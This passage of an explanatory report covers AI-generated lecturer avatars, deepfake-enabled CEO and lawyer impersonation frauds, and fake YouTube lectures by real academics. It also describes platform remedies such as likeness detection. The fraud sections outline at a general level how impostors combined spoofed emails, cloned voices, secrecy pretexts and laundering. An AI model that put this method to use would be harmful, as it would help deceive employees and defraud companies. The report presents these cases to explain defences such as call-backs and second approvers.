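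The Murcia experiment mainly tested the effect of disclosure. Half the students received a form stating that AI had generated the video, and they rated it 5.65 on average, compared with 6.14 among the others. This gap is fairly weak evidence that the notice lowered ratings. The students had also rated a written explanation of the same concept, and when the researchers compared each student's two ratings, the effect of the notice was no longer significant (p = 0.354). The written explanation was also AI-generated, by ChatGPT, but the researchers did not tell either group this.

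Ten of the 48 informed students rated the video at least two points below the text, compared with four of the 49 who had not been told. Several of the informed students also complained about the video's artificial appearance.

*Can AI-powered avatars replace human trainers?* (Lind, 2024) compared human and synthetic trainers in workplace training. Over 250 professionals watched one or the other, and their quiz scores and ratings did not differ significantly. More than half of those who saw the synthetic trainer did not notice that it was synthetic, but viewers who believed their trainer was synthetic gave slightly lower ratings. The belief may have lowered their ratings, or people who disliked a video may have been quicker to suspect AI.

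Neither experiment shows how a notice affects learning. Li and colleagues tested this for text by falsely telling some readers that AI had written a food hygiene lesson. Those readers scored 56.9 on recall, compared with 56.7 for readers who believed a person had written it. However, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that people retained 17% less information from a public health message, and found it less credible, when it carried a notice that AI had produced it. Perhaps readers who are about to take a test study the text regardless, while people reading a health message can stop paying attention. The effect of a notice on a lecture avatar could therefore depend on whether the video counts towards a grade.

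In the same experiment, trust in the source also fell substantially when people learned only afterwards that AI had been involved. This matters more for a lecturer than for an anonymous advertiser, because she will face the same students for the rest of the semester and one of them is likely to find out. Losing half a point on a seven-point scale by disclosing the use of AI seems reasonable if it avoids that loss of trust.

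A notice can also identify the person who checked the content. In a university course, *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI study materials with a label stating that an expert had checked them. Students trusted the checker, whom they knew from tutorials, and not the AI model. Because a label can remain in use after careful checking has stopped, the study recommends recording who checked what, and when. An avatar video could therefore carry a notice such as "AI-generated video; script checked by Dr Smith on 3 March", so that students know whom to ask if something is wrong.

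### Time, translation and access

Netland and colleagues needed about 3 hours to write the script for each human-made video, 1 hour to record it, and 12 to 24 hours to produce it. The AI versions usually took 3 to 4 hours and never more than 8. Most of the saving cannot come from the avatar, which replaced only the hour of recording and perhaps some of the editing. Much of the rest came from generating scripts and from not having to search picture libraries for illustrations. A lecturer could use the same tools and still record her own voice.

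The avatar saves more when the material changes often or the lecturer needs many takes. Xu and colleagues point out that teachers often rehearse and record repeatedly until they are satisfied.

Copying a particular teacher looks most useful for translation. Most massive open online courses are in English, and Gazis and colleagues argue that one instructor could now teach in several languages while keeping her own face and voice. They cite SeamlessM4T, which translates speech and text in up to 100 languages. But the technical possibility is much better established than the effect on students. *A Mixed-Method Study of AI-Generated Bilingual Avatars* examines how offering avatar lectures in English and Chinese affects engagement in a self-paced course, and notes that little research has followed students' use of such tools over time.

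A useful trial would compare a lip-synced translation with ordinary dubbing and with translated subtitles. If all three worked equally well, subtitles would be preferable because they are cheaper and easier to check. A lecturer who doesn't speak Portuguese will not notice a mistranslated technical term in the Portuguese version of her video, so someone who does speak it has to watch the video before students do.

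Most of the accessibility benefit comes from accurate captions, a transcript and clear speech. A moving face may also help some listeners. *ALIVE* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2025) cites research in which people found speech more intelligible with an animated face than with sound alone. This is a reason to make the lip movements accurate, whether the face is invented or copied.

### Copies that answer questions

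Islam and colleagues built ALIVE, an interactive version of a medical imaging course that Wang teaches. When a student pauses the lecture and asks a question, the program searches the transcript for passages that are similar in meaning to the question and near the point where the student stopped. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, and the student can read it or have Wang's avatar speak it. Everything runs on a local computer, so questions and recordings stay private. Islam and colleagues measured how well the program finds passages, how long it takes and how users experience it, but they did not run a controlled test of learning.

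*Generative Lecture* (Jo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar system with conventional lecture videos. The system places a clone of the instructor inside an existing lecture video, where it answers questions and adds diagrams, examples and quizzes. Twelve students used it for one lecture and a conventional video for another. The comparison was demanding because the conventional video also came with quizzes and free access to ChatGPT and web search. Students were less frustrated and more engaged with the clone, but neither result shows that they learned more, and the sample was very small.

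The reduced frustration is consistent with earlier interviews, in which students said that leaving the video to ask ChatGPT broke their concentration. A text box next to the video might solve the same problem. Jo and colleagues changed the avatar, the extra visuals and the position of the answers at the same time, so they cannot say how much the instructor's face contributed.

Five university instructors thought the system could reduce their workload and bring them more honest feedback, but they worried about faulty visuals and about clones speaking on their behalf. With a clone, students may reasonably blame the lecturer for the software's mistakes.

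### Objections to synthetic lecturers

The loss of social presence is the best-supported objection, given the Turkish and Chinese results. Test scores held up in these experiments, but participants had strong reasons to keep watching. The Turkish students sat in a computer laboratory with headphones on, the ETH participants had to pass attention checks to be paid, and participants in the food hygiene survey could not continue until the video had finished. In an ordinary online course, a bored student can close the tab, so lower engagement could reduce learning in ways these experiments could not detect.

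Some staff will fear replacement, and the ETH results could encourage a university to try it, since AI videos were much cheaper and exam scores were about the same. Gazis and colleagues say the aim should be to support human teaching, but that intention won't protect anyone's job. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan point out that presenting content is only a small part of education, which limits what the experiments can justify. The experiments tested explanations lasting a few minutes, not whether an avatar can supervise a dissertation or notice that a student has stopped attending. *Student Reactions to AI-Replicant Professor in an Econ 101 Teaching Video* adds that many campus students enrol precisely for contact with staff.

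Novelty may be making avatars look better than they are. Donald Patterson found that students preferred personalised AI videos to human recordings made for everyone, but he warns that novelty may have inflated this result and that preference is not the same as learning. Herbert and Dołżycka cite reviews in which AI-powered agents had larger effects in shorter courses, which is consistent with the appeal wearing off. The Turkish students had more exposure than most, with two ten-minute lectures in two weeks. *Deepfake-Style AI Tutors in Higher Education* (2025), a review of 42 studies, lists the effect of repeated exposure on trust as an open question.

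Many of these experiments used software from 2023. Newer programs have better voices and movement, so complaints about robotic speech should become rarer. Greater realism may not restore the feeling of contact with a teacher, however, if students know that she never recorded the lecture.

### When a copy of a real person is useful

Most of the practical benefits do not depend on whose face is on the screen. Quick corrections, translated explanations, captions and answers at any hour are all possible with an invented lecturer or with no lecturer on screen. There is no evidence that a copy of the real teacher helps students remember more, and research on simpler agents gives some reason to doubt that realism matters much.

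Copying a real lecturer makes most sense when she already appears in the material. If she has a filmed course in English and wants to offer it in Spanish, re-editing her lip movements is enough, whereas replacing her with a stock figure would mean remaking the video. A lecturer who has lost her voice could also have good reason to use a clone of it with students who know her. This continuity may be worth having even if test scores stay the same.

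Trust is a weaker reason for making a synthetic copy of a lecturer. Students seem to care that a person they know vouches for the material, but the lecturer's name and a record that the material was checked can show this without imitating her. For a weekly deadline reminder, a drawn figure with her name underneath would probably be enough, and nobody could later use the file to make her appear to sell investments.

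## A $129 million fraud by impersonated executives and lawyers

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, who allegedly belonged to a group that used AI to imitate company executives and took more than $129 million. In the title of the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI in general. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. The following account of their conduct consists of allegations that no court has tried, and the law presumes the men innocent.

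If the prosecutors are right, the four questions are easy to answer here, because the callers used executives' faces and voices without permission, hid this from the employees they spoke to, and lied about the deal. But an employee on the phone knew none of this, and it is harder to say how she could have found out before she sent the money.

### The alleged sequence

The group often approached someone in a company's accounts department, according to the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. She then received a phone or video call in which she heard the executive's voice and sometimes saw his face. The supposed executive told her to contact a lawyer at a major law firm who was working on the same deal. The lawyer,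 also an impostor, told her where to wire the money.

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a failed attempt from the indictment. In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, that began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on". The other companies involved supposedly required a nondisclosure agreement, and the employee was told to contact a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the investment firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

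The nondisclosure agreement gave the employee a respectable reason not to ask a colleague whether the request was odd. After speaking to both men, the employee could believe that the lawyer had independently confirmed the request, but the fraudsters had presumably supplied the lawyer's contact details.

Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The script included language meant to persuade employees not to discuss the calls with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds. The money went to accounts in nine countries, including Portugal and Singapore, and the group then converted it into cryptocurrency.

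The scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to *Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme* (Smith, 2026). The prosecutors list six losses totalling about $31.9 million, a quarter of the $129 million. A bank in Rhode Island lost the least, $2.7 million, and a financial technology company in the United Kingdom lost the most, $11.6 million. Two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food company lost between $3 million and $5.2 million each. The six losses average $5.3 million, though the prosecutors may have chosen to list large ones. In an older case, described in the US Department of Justice's *25 defendants convicted international 215m scam targeted 1000 victims*, the average loss was about $215,000.

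Most attempts seem to have failed. The Associated Press reported that the group targeted thousands of companies, while Edelson's Hebrew-language report (2026) puts the number that lost money in the dozens. Each success brought in several million dollars on average, so the group could profit despite many failures.

### The part played by AI

Prosecutors have published little about the technology, and the Justice Department's statement does not name the software or explain how it worked during a call. According to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026), they allege that the group imitated "voices and/or images". The Associated Press reports that the callers mimicked the executive's voice and "sometimes" his image. Some victims therefore never saw a face, and it is unclear how much of the $129 million involved synthetic speaking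 video.

The group could plausibly have used voice conversion of the kind OpenVoice uses, with a person speaking in place of the stock voice. If the conversion was fast enough, the caller could have answered any question, because a person would still be choosing the words. The group could also have typed replies for a cloned voice to read, or played prepared sentences, but both would have made a natural conversation harder.

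Accounts differ on how the group impersonated the lawyers. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the group used AI to look and sound like them, and the Justice Department's statement also mentions imitating lawyers. Soall's handwritten script suggests that the group relied heavily on acting. An accounts employee who has never spoken to a particular London lawyer can't compare the caller's voice with his, so a clone would add little unless she had found a recording of him. The imitation matters much more with her own chief executive, whom she may have heard at staff meetings.

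The rest of the alleged method is older than these tools. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes men who telephoned European companies, posed as senior executives and asked for transfers. Criminals in many countries used this "fake-CEO scam", which is believed to have cost companies $1.8 billion in two years. In another case, according to JNS's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel*, the defendants used false email accounts and forged documents. They impersonated a Chanel employee and persuaded a perfume retailer to send almost $6.2 million to a Bulgarian bank account. An earlier US Department of Justice complaint describes an impostor who posed as the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of a private equity firm. He invented an internal investigation and contacted four companies the firm owned, using the same phone number each time.

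People can commit this fraud without AI, and often have. AI defeats one informal check that used to work fairly well, the employee's familiarity with her boss's voice. The public evidence is not enough to estimate how much money that check would have saved in this case. That would require comparing the companies that received a cloned call with similar ones that received only emails.

### The Arup theft

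The best-known fraud of this type was in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, and suspected a scam. The employee stopped suspecting one after joining a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several other colleagues. Every other participant was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later by checking with head office.

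According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from publicly available recordings of the people they imitated, although the case is often retold as a live conversation with deepfakes. The figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave instructions, but did not really interact with the employee, and the meeting ended abruptly. The fraudsters kept in touch afterwards through messages, emails and one-to-one video calls. In their account, the police do not explain how the fraudsters made those calls.

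In both cases, the fraudsters posed as a senior executive with a secret deal and used a call to overcome doubts that a written message might raise. In the American case, a supposed outsider confirmed the request. At Arup, the employee saw several familiar colleagues treat the request as normal, which may be more persuasive than seeing only one.

A prepared video cannot answer an unexpected question. If the Arup employee had interrupted to ask the financial officer about something they had discussed the week before, the figure would have kept talking or the call would have dropped. This was a reasonable test in early 2024, but it is a poor one now because a fraudster behind a live avatar such as AVTR-1 can respond to the question or say that the line is bad. Questions about shared memories still help if the answer is private, but an employee can easily choose one whose answer is in a stolen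 email.

### How large the problem is

The FBI's *2025 Internet Crime Report* gives the most useful official figures for the United States. The bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of nearly $893 million. Over $632 million of that was investment fraud. The mean loss and the investment share are therefore

$893 million ÷ 22,364 ≈ $40,000 per complaint

$632 million ÷ $893 million ≈ 71%.

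The typical loss was probably well below $40,000, since a few very large cases can raise the mean. One theft the size of Arup's equals the losses from about 640 average complaints. The investment share also suggests that the usual victim is a person who puts savings into a false scheme, much like the people who might believe the stranger's clip of the lecturer. Companies that wire money for a secret acquisition are probably less common victims.

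These counts can be too high because they depend on what people tell the FBI. A victim may assume that a convincing caller used AI when the caller was a good actor. Someone who lost money to a website that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" could mention AI even if the criminals never used any. The total also includes the full loss from cases where AI played only a small part, such as correcting the grammar in an email.

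These figures can also be too low. Victims who don't realise that the voice was synthetic have no reason to mention AI, and better imitations will leave more victims unaware. Some people are too embarrassed to report a fraud, and a company may want to hide it from customers and shareholders. Victims outside the United States may report only to their own police.

The New York case gives a rough idea of how much could be missing from the FBI's figures. Spread evenly over 20 months, the $129 million comes to about $77 million for 2025. The FBI's total for AI-related losses that year, excluding investment fraud, was about $261 million. If every victim had complained to the FBI and mentioned AI, this one group would account for nearly 30% of that total. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many comparable losses, perhaps including most of these, were not reported to the FBI or were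 reported without any mention of AI.

Older methods of payment fraud still account for larger losses in the official data. For 2024, the FBI recorded $2.77 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use false or stolen email accounts to redirect company payments. That is about three times all the AI-related losses reported for 2025, although some of the email frauds may have involved AI that nobody noticed.

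Estimates from companies that sell advice or security products are often much higher. Deloitte, a consultancy, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so the forecast appears to cover fraud in general, including fraud that would have happened without AI. Regula, which sells identity checks, surveyed businesses in 2024 and reported an average loss to deepfakes of nearly $450,000, eleven times the FBI's mean. Businesses have more to steal than individuals, which explains part of the gap. But managers who answer such surveys are estimating from memory, and the companies that publish the results benefit when the threat looks large.

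### Checking the payment instead of the picture

An employee can handle a payment request safely by checking outside the call whether the chief executive wants the payment, even if she can't tell whether the video is synthetic.

The simplest procedure is a call-back, in which the employee ends the conversation and phones the executive on a number from the company's own directory, because a number given in the message or by the caller may lead back to the fraudsters. She should likewise reach the lawyer through the law firm's main switchboard. In the alleged scheme, a call-back to the executive would have exposed the fraud before the lawyer became involved. If she had skipped that call, one to the real law firm would probably have exposed it at the next step. A call to the private equity firm's office could also have exposed the impostor who posed as a general counsel, because it would have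 reached the real one.

A second approver is another employee who must release the payment before the bank receives it. This check can stop a fraud even after the first employee has been deceived. In the near miss in October 2024, the employee had already authorised the transfer when the operations department stopped it. Its staff had presumably not spoken to the false executive, so they could judge the payment without being swayed by a familiar voice.

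That independence is easily lost if the first employee tells the second that she has just spoken to the chief executive, because the second may then approve the payment based on the same fake call. Fraudsters could also invite both of them to the meeting. The second approver should therefore make a separate call-back, or at least see a record of one. No nondisclosure agreement should exclude the people who approve payments, and a company can tell its staff this in advance so that they treat a demand for secrecy as a reason to stop.

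The third procedure is to delay unusual payments, such as a large first payment to a new account. The company holds the transfer for a day or two even after both employees have approved it. This gives the employee time to have doubts and somebody else time to notice the entry, though the delay does not detect anything by itself. Money is much harder to recover once it has left the company. In the New York case it went abroad and then into cryptocurrency.

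At Arup, a one-day hold might not have been enough, because the employee contacted head office only about a week later. A short hold would be much more useful if the real financial officer were notified whenever one began. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so a rule covering only single payments above $2 million could have missed many of them. A limit should apply to the running total for each new recipient and each deal, including deals that spread the money over several accounts.

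The table shows where each procedure would have acted in the alleged scheme.

| Procedure | Point at which it stops the fraud | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back on a known number | After the false executive's call, or after the false lawyer's | A few minutes, and some awkwardness with the boss | The employee uses a number from the fraudsters, or skips the call because the deal is secret |
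| Second approver | After the employee authorises the transfer, before the bank receives it | Another person's time, and cover for absences | The second person relies on the first person's account of the call |
| Delay on unusual payments | After approval, before the money leaves | Late payments and possibly missed deadlines | Nobody checks anything during the delay, or staff waive it for urgent deals |

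The staff time is cheap compared with the losses. Suppose a company makes 200 unusual payments a year, each call-back takes ten minutes, and an hour of staff time costs $60. The procedure then takes about 33 hours and costs $2,000 a year. If it would reliably prevent a $5 million theft, it pays for itself when the chance of such a theft is above

$2,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.04% a year,

or one in 2,500. The calculation leaves out the less predictable costs. A real acquisition may depend on a payment by five o'clock, and a supplier who waits two extra days for every first payment may ask for better terms. This is a good reason to apply the delay narrowly and the call-back widely.

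The awkwardness of calling back may be the most serious obstacle. An accounts clerk who hangs up on the chief executive and rings him back risks annoying him if the call was genuine, and fraudsters rely on that. The executive can remove most of the risk by telling staff beforehand that he expects the call-back and will never ask anyone to skip it. If he is on a plane, a named deputy can confirm the request, or the payment can wait.

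These procedures can still fail if a criminal controls the executive's real phone and answers the call-back, or if a dishonest employee helps from inside. Software that checks live calls for signs of AI could add a warning, but a company that relied on it alone could still lose money to a human impersonator with a good script.

An employee can also call back to distinguish a legitimate synthetic video from a fraudulent one. A chief executive might really use an avatar to send instructions to offices in several languages. When the employee rings him, he can confirm that he sent the video, or deny it if a criminal did. The method works because she knows whom to call, has a reason to call and can hold the money until he answers. Someone who comes across a YouTube lecture by a synthetic copy of an academic usually has no number to call and is unlikely to look for one.

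## Fake lectures by real academics

In early September 2026, a YouTube channel called "Dr. Jiří Grygar vysvětluje" ("Dr Jiří Grygar explains") began to publish fake lectures by Jiří Grygar, a 90-year-old astronomer whom many Czechs know from decades of popular talks. The lectures, none of which Grygar had recorded, covered life after death, where aliens are, and whether Jesus will also raise people who were cremated. In about five weeks the channel posted ten videos, drew about 147,000 views and gained more than a thousand subscribers, according to Slížek's *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech*.

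Viewers of the fake Grygar lectures had less reason to be careful than an accounts employee who is asked to send money in a payment fraud. They only had to watch, and those who were deceived lost nothing they would notice. The objections came from people who knew the astronomer.

### The false Grygar

Somebody sent the astronomer's son, the journalist Lukáš Grygar, a link through social media. The channel's description claimed that Jiří Grygar had given his personal permission. The son thought this was nonsense but checked anyway, in case the maker had meant well. The channel gave no contact address, so he wrote under several videos that neither his father nor the family agreed to them, and demanded that the channel close. Nobody replied. Some other commenters believed the lectures and others disputed them.

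The voice and manner of speaking matched the real ones very closely, but the face was less accurate. It changed from video to video, and the son thought it made his father look fifteen or twenty years younger. Presumably the maker used older recordings, which are plentiful.

On 24 September, iROZHLAS.cz (2026), Czech Radio's news site, reported that the lectures looked like ordinary recordings but were generated by AI, and that Grygar had nothing to do with them. The channel kept collecting views for about two more weeks. When the son reported it to YouTube, the platform immediately sent an automatic acknowledgement. He then filed a criminal complaint against the channel's operator and asked his Facebook followers to report the channel.

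Slížek describes the purpose of such videos as advertising income. YouTube normally shares advertising revenue with a channel of full-length videos only once it has 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within a year. The false Grygar had just passed the first figure. To reach the second, his 147,000 views would have had to last, on average,

4,000 × 60 ÷ 147,000 ≈ 1.6 minutes,

which is not much for a lecture. Suppose YouTube then admitted the channel and it earned $2 per thousand views. Another 147,000 views would bring in about $290. That is poor pay for somebody who has to write and film ten lectures, but it may be worthwhile for somebody whose software does both and who runs twenty such channels with twenty different scientists.

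### Chernigovskaya and Mearsheimer

Tatiana Chernigovskaya directs the Institute for Cognitive Research at St Petersburg University and is one of Russia's best-known lecturers on language and the brain. On 30 October 2026, CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that the university was fighting fake clips that used her image, and named her scientific authority as one of the main things the makers wanted to exploit. She has the backing of a large university with lawyers, a press office and a website where people can check whether she really said something, whereas Grygar's defence began with his son posting comments under the videos.

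John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had the same problem on a larger scale. His office counted 43 YouTube channels that used AI copies of him, some of which commented on current disputes between China, Japan and the United States. The office had to assign an employee to the work. YouTube eventually closed 41 of the channels, but it took months, and many of the clips had already been widely watched. Mearsheimer also planned his own channel so that viewers could find his real lectures.

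That last measure is probably the most useful, but it only helps viewers who wonder whether a clip is real and go to check, and most people who come across a lecture in their recommendations won't.

### Why lecturers make good material

Lecturers are easy to copy because their work consists of talking to a camera or a room. A typical recording has one speaker, a microphone close to the mouth, steady light and an hour without interruptions, which is much more than OpenVoice and Ditto need. Times Higher Education's *Deepfakes are coming for higher education. What can we do to prepare?* (2024) reported that one app already needed only two minutes of footage to make a copy that fooled close friends and relatives. With hundreds of hours of lectures to choose from, someone making a fake can pick the cleanest passage.

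The lecture format also helps to hide flaws in a synthetic video. Viewers expect a lecturer to stand fairly still in front of a dull background, so a talking portrait that would look stiff in a film can pass in a lecture. They are also used to a picture, such as one of a galaxy, filling the screen for two minutes, which hides the speaker.

People rely on Grygar for astronomy because they can't check most of it themselves. Anyone who uses his face in a fake lecture benefits from their trust without having earned it. Trust in academics could also be exploited in other ways. Times Higher Education raises the possibility of an applicant submitting a fake video recommendation from a well-known professor.

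An academic's well-known opinions make false statements attributed to him easier to believe. Grygar is a practising Catholic who has spoken publicly about science and faith, and a long-standing opponent of pseudoscience. A video in which he discusses God is in character, and a viewer who accepts it may also accept one on esoteric ideas he has spent years arguing against. Mearsheimer has long argued that the West provoked the war in Ukraine and that the United States and China are heading for a dangerous rivalry, so an invented sentence about Taiwan only has to go a little further than his real views and still sounds like something he would say.

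It also makes the correction awkward. Whereas a chemist who appears to endorse astrology can simply deny it, Mearsheimer has to explain how his own view differs from the similar one in the clip.

### A principal in Maryland

Someone with a grudge can target an educator who isn't famous. In January 2024, an audio-only recording circulated in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about students and staff. The school district put him on leave, he received threats, and police guarded his home. Investigators concluded that the recording was fake and, in April 2024, arrested the school's athletic director, whose handling of school money Eiswert had been looking into. A year later the athletic director entered an Alford plea, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, to a misdemeanour charge of disrupting school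 operations, and received four months in jail. The sentence looks short given the damage, and the charge concerned the disturbance at the school more than the use of Eiswert's voice. Grygar could rely on a national broadcaster to say that the lectures were false, whereas Eiswert's audience was largely the parents, pupils and colleagues he had to face at work.

### Reporting a fake lecture

A person who finds a fake of herself on YouTube has three older remedies, and each of them fits only some fakes.

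A privacy complaint to YouTube is the most direct option. YouTube accepts these complaints about AI content that reproduces someone's face or voice. The person shown or an authorised representative should normally file the complaint, identifying the video and the passage. Reviewers consider factors including whether the clip is realistic, whether viewers can tell who it shows, whether it carries a label, and whether it is parody or has some public interest. YouTube doesn't promise to remove every video people complain about.

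Lukáš Grygar does not seem to have found this form. He told Slížek he was surprised that he could report the imitation of another channel but not of a person. He picked "legal issue" from the menu, which opened a form where he could give details, and added links to genuine recordings of his father for comparison. If a journalist with a strong motive has trouble finding the right form, most people will too.

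A copyright notice asks a platform to remove material that copies someone's work. It can be quick, because in the United States a platform that ignores a valid notice risks being liable itself. However, people don't own copyright in their own faces or voices. A lecturer can use a notice if the fake reuses footage of her, for example with new lip movements on an old recording, and she holds the rights to that footage. Often the university or a broadcaster holds them instead. If the maker animated her staff photograph, the photographer may have the claim.

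An impersonation report targets a whole channel, so one report could have removed all ten Grygar lectures. Mearsheimer's office found that it could use this route only when his name or picture appeared in the channel's title, description or profile image. For every other channel, it had to file a separate request for each video. The Grygar channel qualified because its title included his name. An imitator could have avoided this kind of report by using Grygar's name only in the individual videos and giving the channel a generic title.

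Before trying to have the videos removed, the victim should save links, dates and screenshots, because removal also deletes the evidence she would need for the police. She should also say publicly, on a page that people already associate with her, that the videos are false. She can do both without a reply from the platform.

All three remedies begin with somebody finding the video. Grygar's son learned of the channel by luck.

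### Likeness detection

YouTube's newer tool does the searching itself. Likeness detection compares uploads with the faces of people who have signed up, as Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes. It works as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** The person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel. She agrees to a biometric search, photographs a government-issued ID and records a short video of her face. Verification can take up to five days.
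2. **Matching.** From the face video, and from pictures of her in her own uploads, the system computes a likeness template, a mathematical description of her face. It then scans every new upload once for faces that fit the template.
3. **Review.** Possible matches appear in a list, which she can filter by number of views or by the size of the channel. For each one she can file a likeness removal request, file a copyright request, or archive the match and leave the video online.
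4. **Claim and dispute.** Since August 2026, a match can lead to a likeness claim, which may block the video completely. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel.

*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, the recording is unaltered, or the person doesn't appear in it. Uploaders who claim consent must document it. That requirement would have been useful with the Grygar channel, which only had to type that it had his permission.

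Likeness detection handles consent better than anything described so far because it lets the person shown say whether she agreed, rather than trying to infer this from the clip. If the lecturer with the statistics course enrols, her list might include both her own welcome clip, posted by a colleague, and the stranger's investment pitch. She would archive the first and file a claim against the second in about a minute. The system doesn't need to be very good at telling real footage from synthetic, and YouTube warns that the list may include genuine clips of the enrolled person.

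However, she has to give YouTube more biometric data to protect the data others have already taken. YouTube keeps the face video, her full legal name and the template for up to three years after she last signed in, but deletes them if she turns the feature off. The details from her ID also go into her Google payments profile, where she has to delete them separately. Staff who review a removal request may see a still from her face video. A separate checkbox lets YouTube use her templates to improve its detection models, and she can withdraw that permission later.

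To find enrolled faces, the system has to scan every face in a video, including those of children and people who never signed up. YouTube says it immediately discards the faces of people who haven't enrolled and can't identify them. Privacy advocates still worry that the tool will make it normal to give biometric data to large platforms, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). The worry is fair, but a lecturer whose face is already in two hundred public videos gives up less by enrolling than someone who has stayed off the internet.

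### Who and what it covers

YouTube opened the tool to creators in its advertising programme in October 2025, to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, and to entertainers and their agents in April. In May it began to admit everyone over 18. According to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), a spokesperson said new creators would get the same protection as those who had been uploading for a decade. In principle, then, an unknown lecturer can use it. In November YouTube still called the tool experimental, and it was not available in some countries.

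The most important limit is that the system scans only new uploads, so a lecturer who enrols after discovering a fake will not get a list of the fakes already online. If Grygar had signed up in October, the scan would have missed all ten lectures. It makes sense to enrol before any fake appears, but that is when people are least inclined to send Google their passport.

The other gap is voice, since the tool matched only faces until at least May. In September, Macdonald's *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (2026) described voice as an additional layer that should make matches more accurate, while Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* said voice would come later. On 4 December, YouTube began to introduce a separate tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists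 as AI changes music*). If the likeness tool uses voice only to support a face match, a fake lecture that puts an academic's speaking voice over a slideshow, with no face on screen, could still go undetected.

This matters for a case like Grygar's, where the voice was excellent but the face was not. A template made from a video of a 90-year-old man might or might not match an unsteady picture of him at 70. YouTube has published no figures on how often the tool misses a fake or flags the wrong person, so the amount of protection it gives is unclear.

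The tool also works only on YouTube. One of the Mearsheimer fakes also appeared on TikTok, and the Maryland recording spread by email and social media. And because the scan matches videos against a template of a real person's face, it cannot detect an invented expert.

In its August announcement, YouTube gave no time limit for reviewing disputes and did not say whether a person looks at each one. Rijo notes that creators had complained in November 2025 that YouTube rejected their appeals within minutes. A wrongly blocked video can lose most of its audience in a few days, so a slow review would hurt an honest uploader nearly as much as a wrong decision.

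### Parody, tribute and translation

Suppose that students make a clip, labelled as a parody, in which the lecturer announces in her own cloned voice that anyone who uses a pie chart will fail. They have used her likeness without asking, and what she says is false, so two of the four answers are bad. Yet the clip seems harmless, because the joke only works if viewers know she didn't say it, whereas the fake Grygar needed viewers to believe that the real Grygar was speaking.

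Google states that labelling a YouTube video as AI-generated does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission", as Rijo reports. The students would therefore have to claim parody, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the clip qualifies. This is sensible, since otherwise anybody could write "satire" at the bottom of a description that few people open. But the lecturer can have a joke about her blocked at least until somebody reviews the dispute, and a more thin-skinned professor might use the tool against critics. The students would be safer using a drawing of her than a realistic face, and they should put the notice in the picture itself, where it is more likely to survive if someone copies the clip.

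A dead scientist can't be asked whether he agrees to a tribute video. He also can't enrol, because enrolment requires a live video of his face. His family may be able to complain on his behalf, but whether they have a legal right to his likeness depends on the country. Much also depends on the script. If a museum has a physicist's avatar read a letter he wrote in 1950, and says so, the words are his and only the performance is new. But if the avatar comments on this year's election, someone else has written the opinion and used his reputation to support it. His family's agreement may make the second video more polite, but it doesn't make the opinion his.

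An avatar that explains the physicist's theory in new, simpler words falls between these two cases. The explanation may be accurate and useful to schoolchildren, but viewers will remember the avatar's words as a quotation. It would be better to have a narrator explain the theory and have the avatar say only what the physicist actually said.

A fan's translation is the most sympathetic case of the three. The fan translates a real lecture into Portuguese, clones the lecturer's voice and edits her lips to match. The ideas are still the lecturer's, and the fan earns nothing. But likeness detection may well flag the video because software has altered her face, and the fan would struggle to dispute a claim. He has no documented consent, the recording has been altered and she does appear in it, so public interest is the only ground left. The lecturer, or whoever owns the recording, could also file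 a copyright notice, because translating a lecture generally requires permission.

The rules can therefore treat the fan much like the maker of the fake Grygar video, although the fan's purpose is nearly the opposite. This makes some sense, because a Portuguese viewer can't tell a faithful translation from one that changes the conclusion, and one of the fake Mearsheimer clips had a Mandarin voiceover.

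The fan can avoid most of the trouble by writing to the lecturer first. He knows whom to ask, and academics tend to be pleased that someone wants to translate them. If she doesn't answer, he can publish subtitles with a link to the original. Subtitles don't alter her face or voice, and anyone who knows both languages can compare them with what she said. He may still need permission to use the recording.

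## AI-generated experts in political videos

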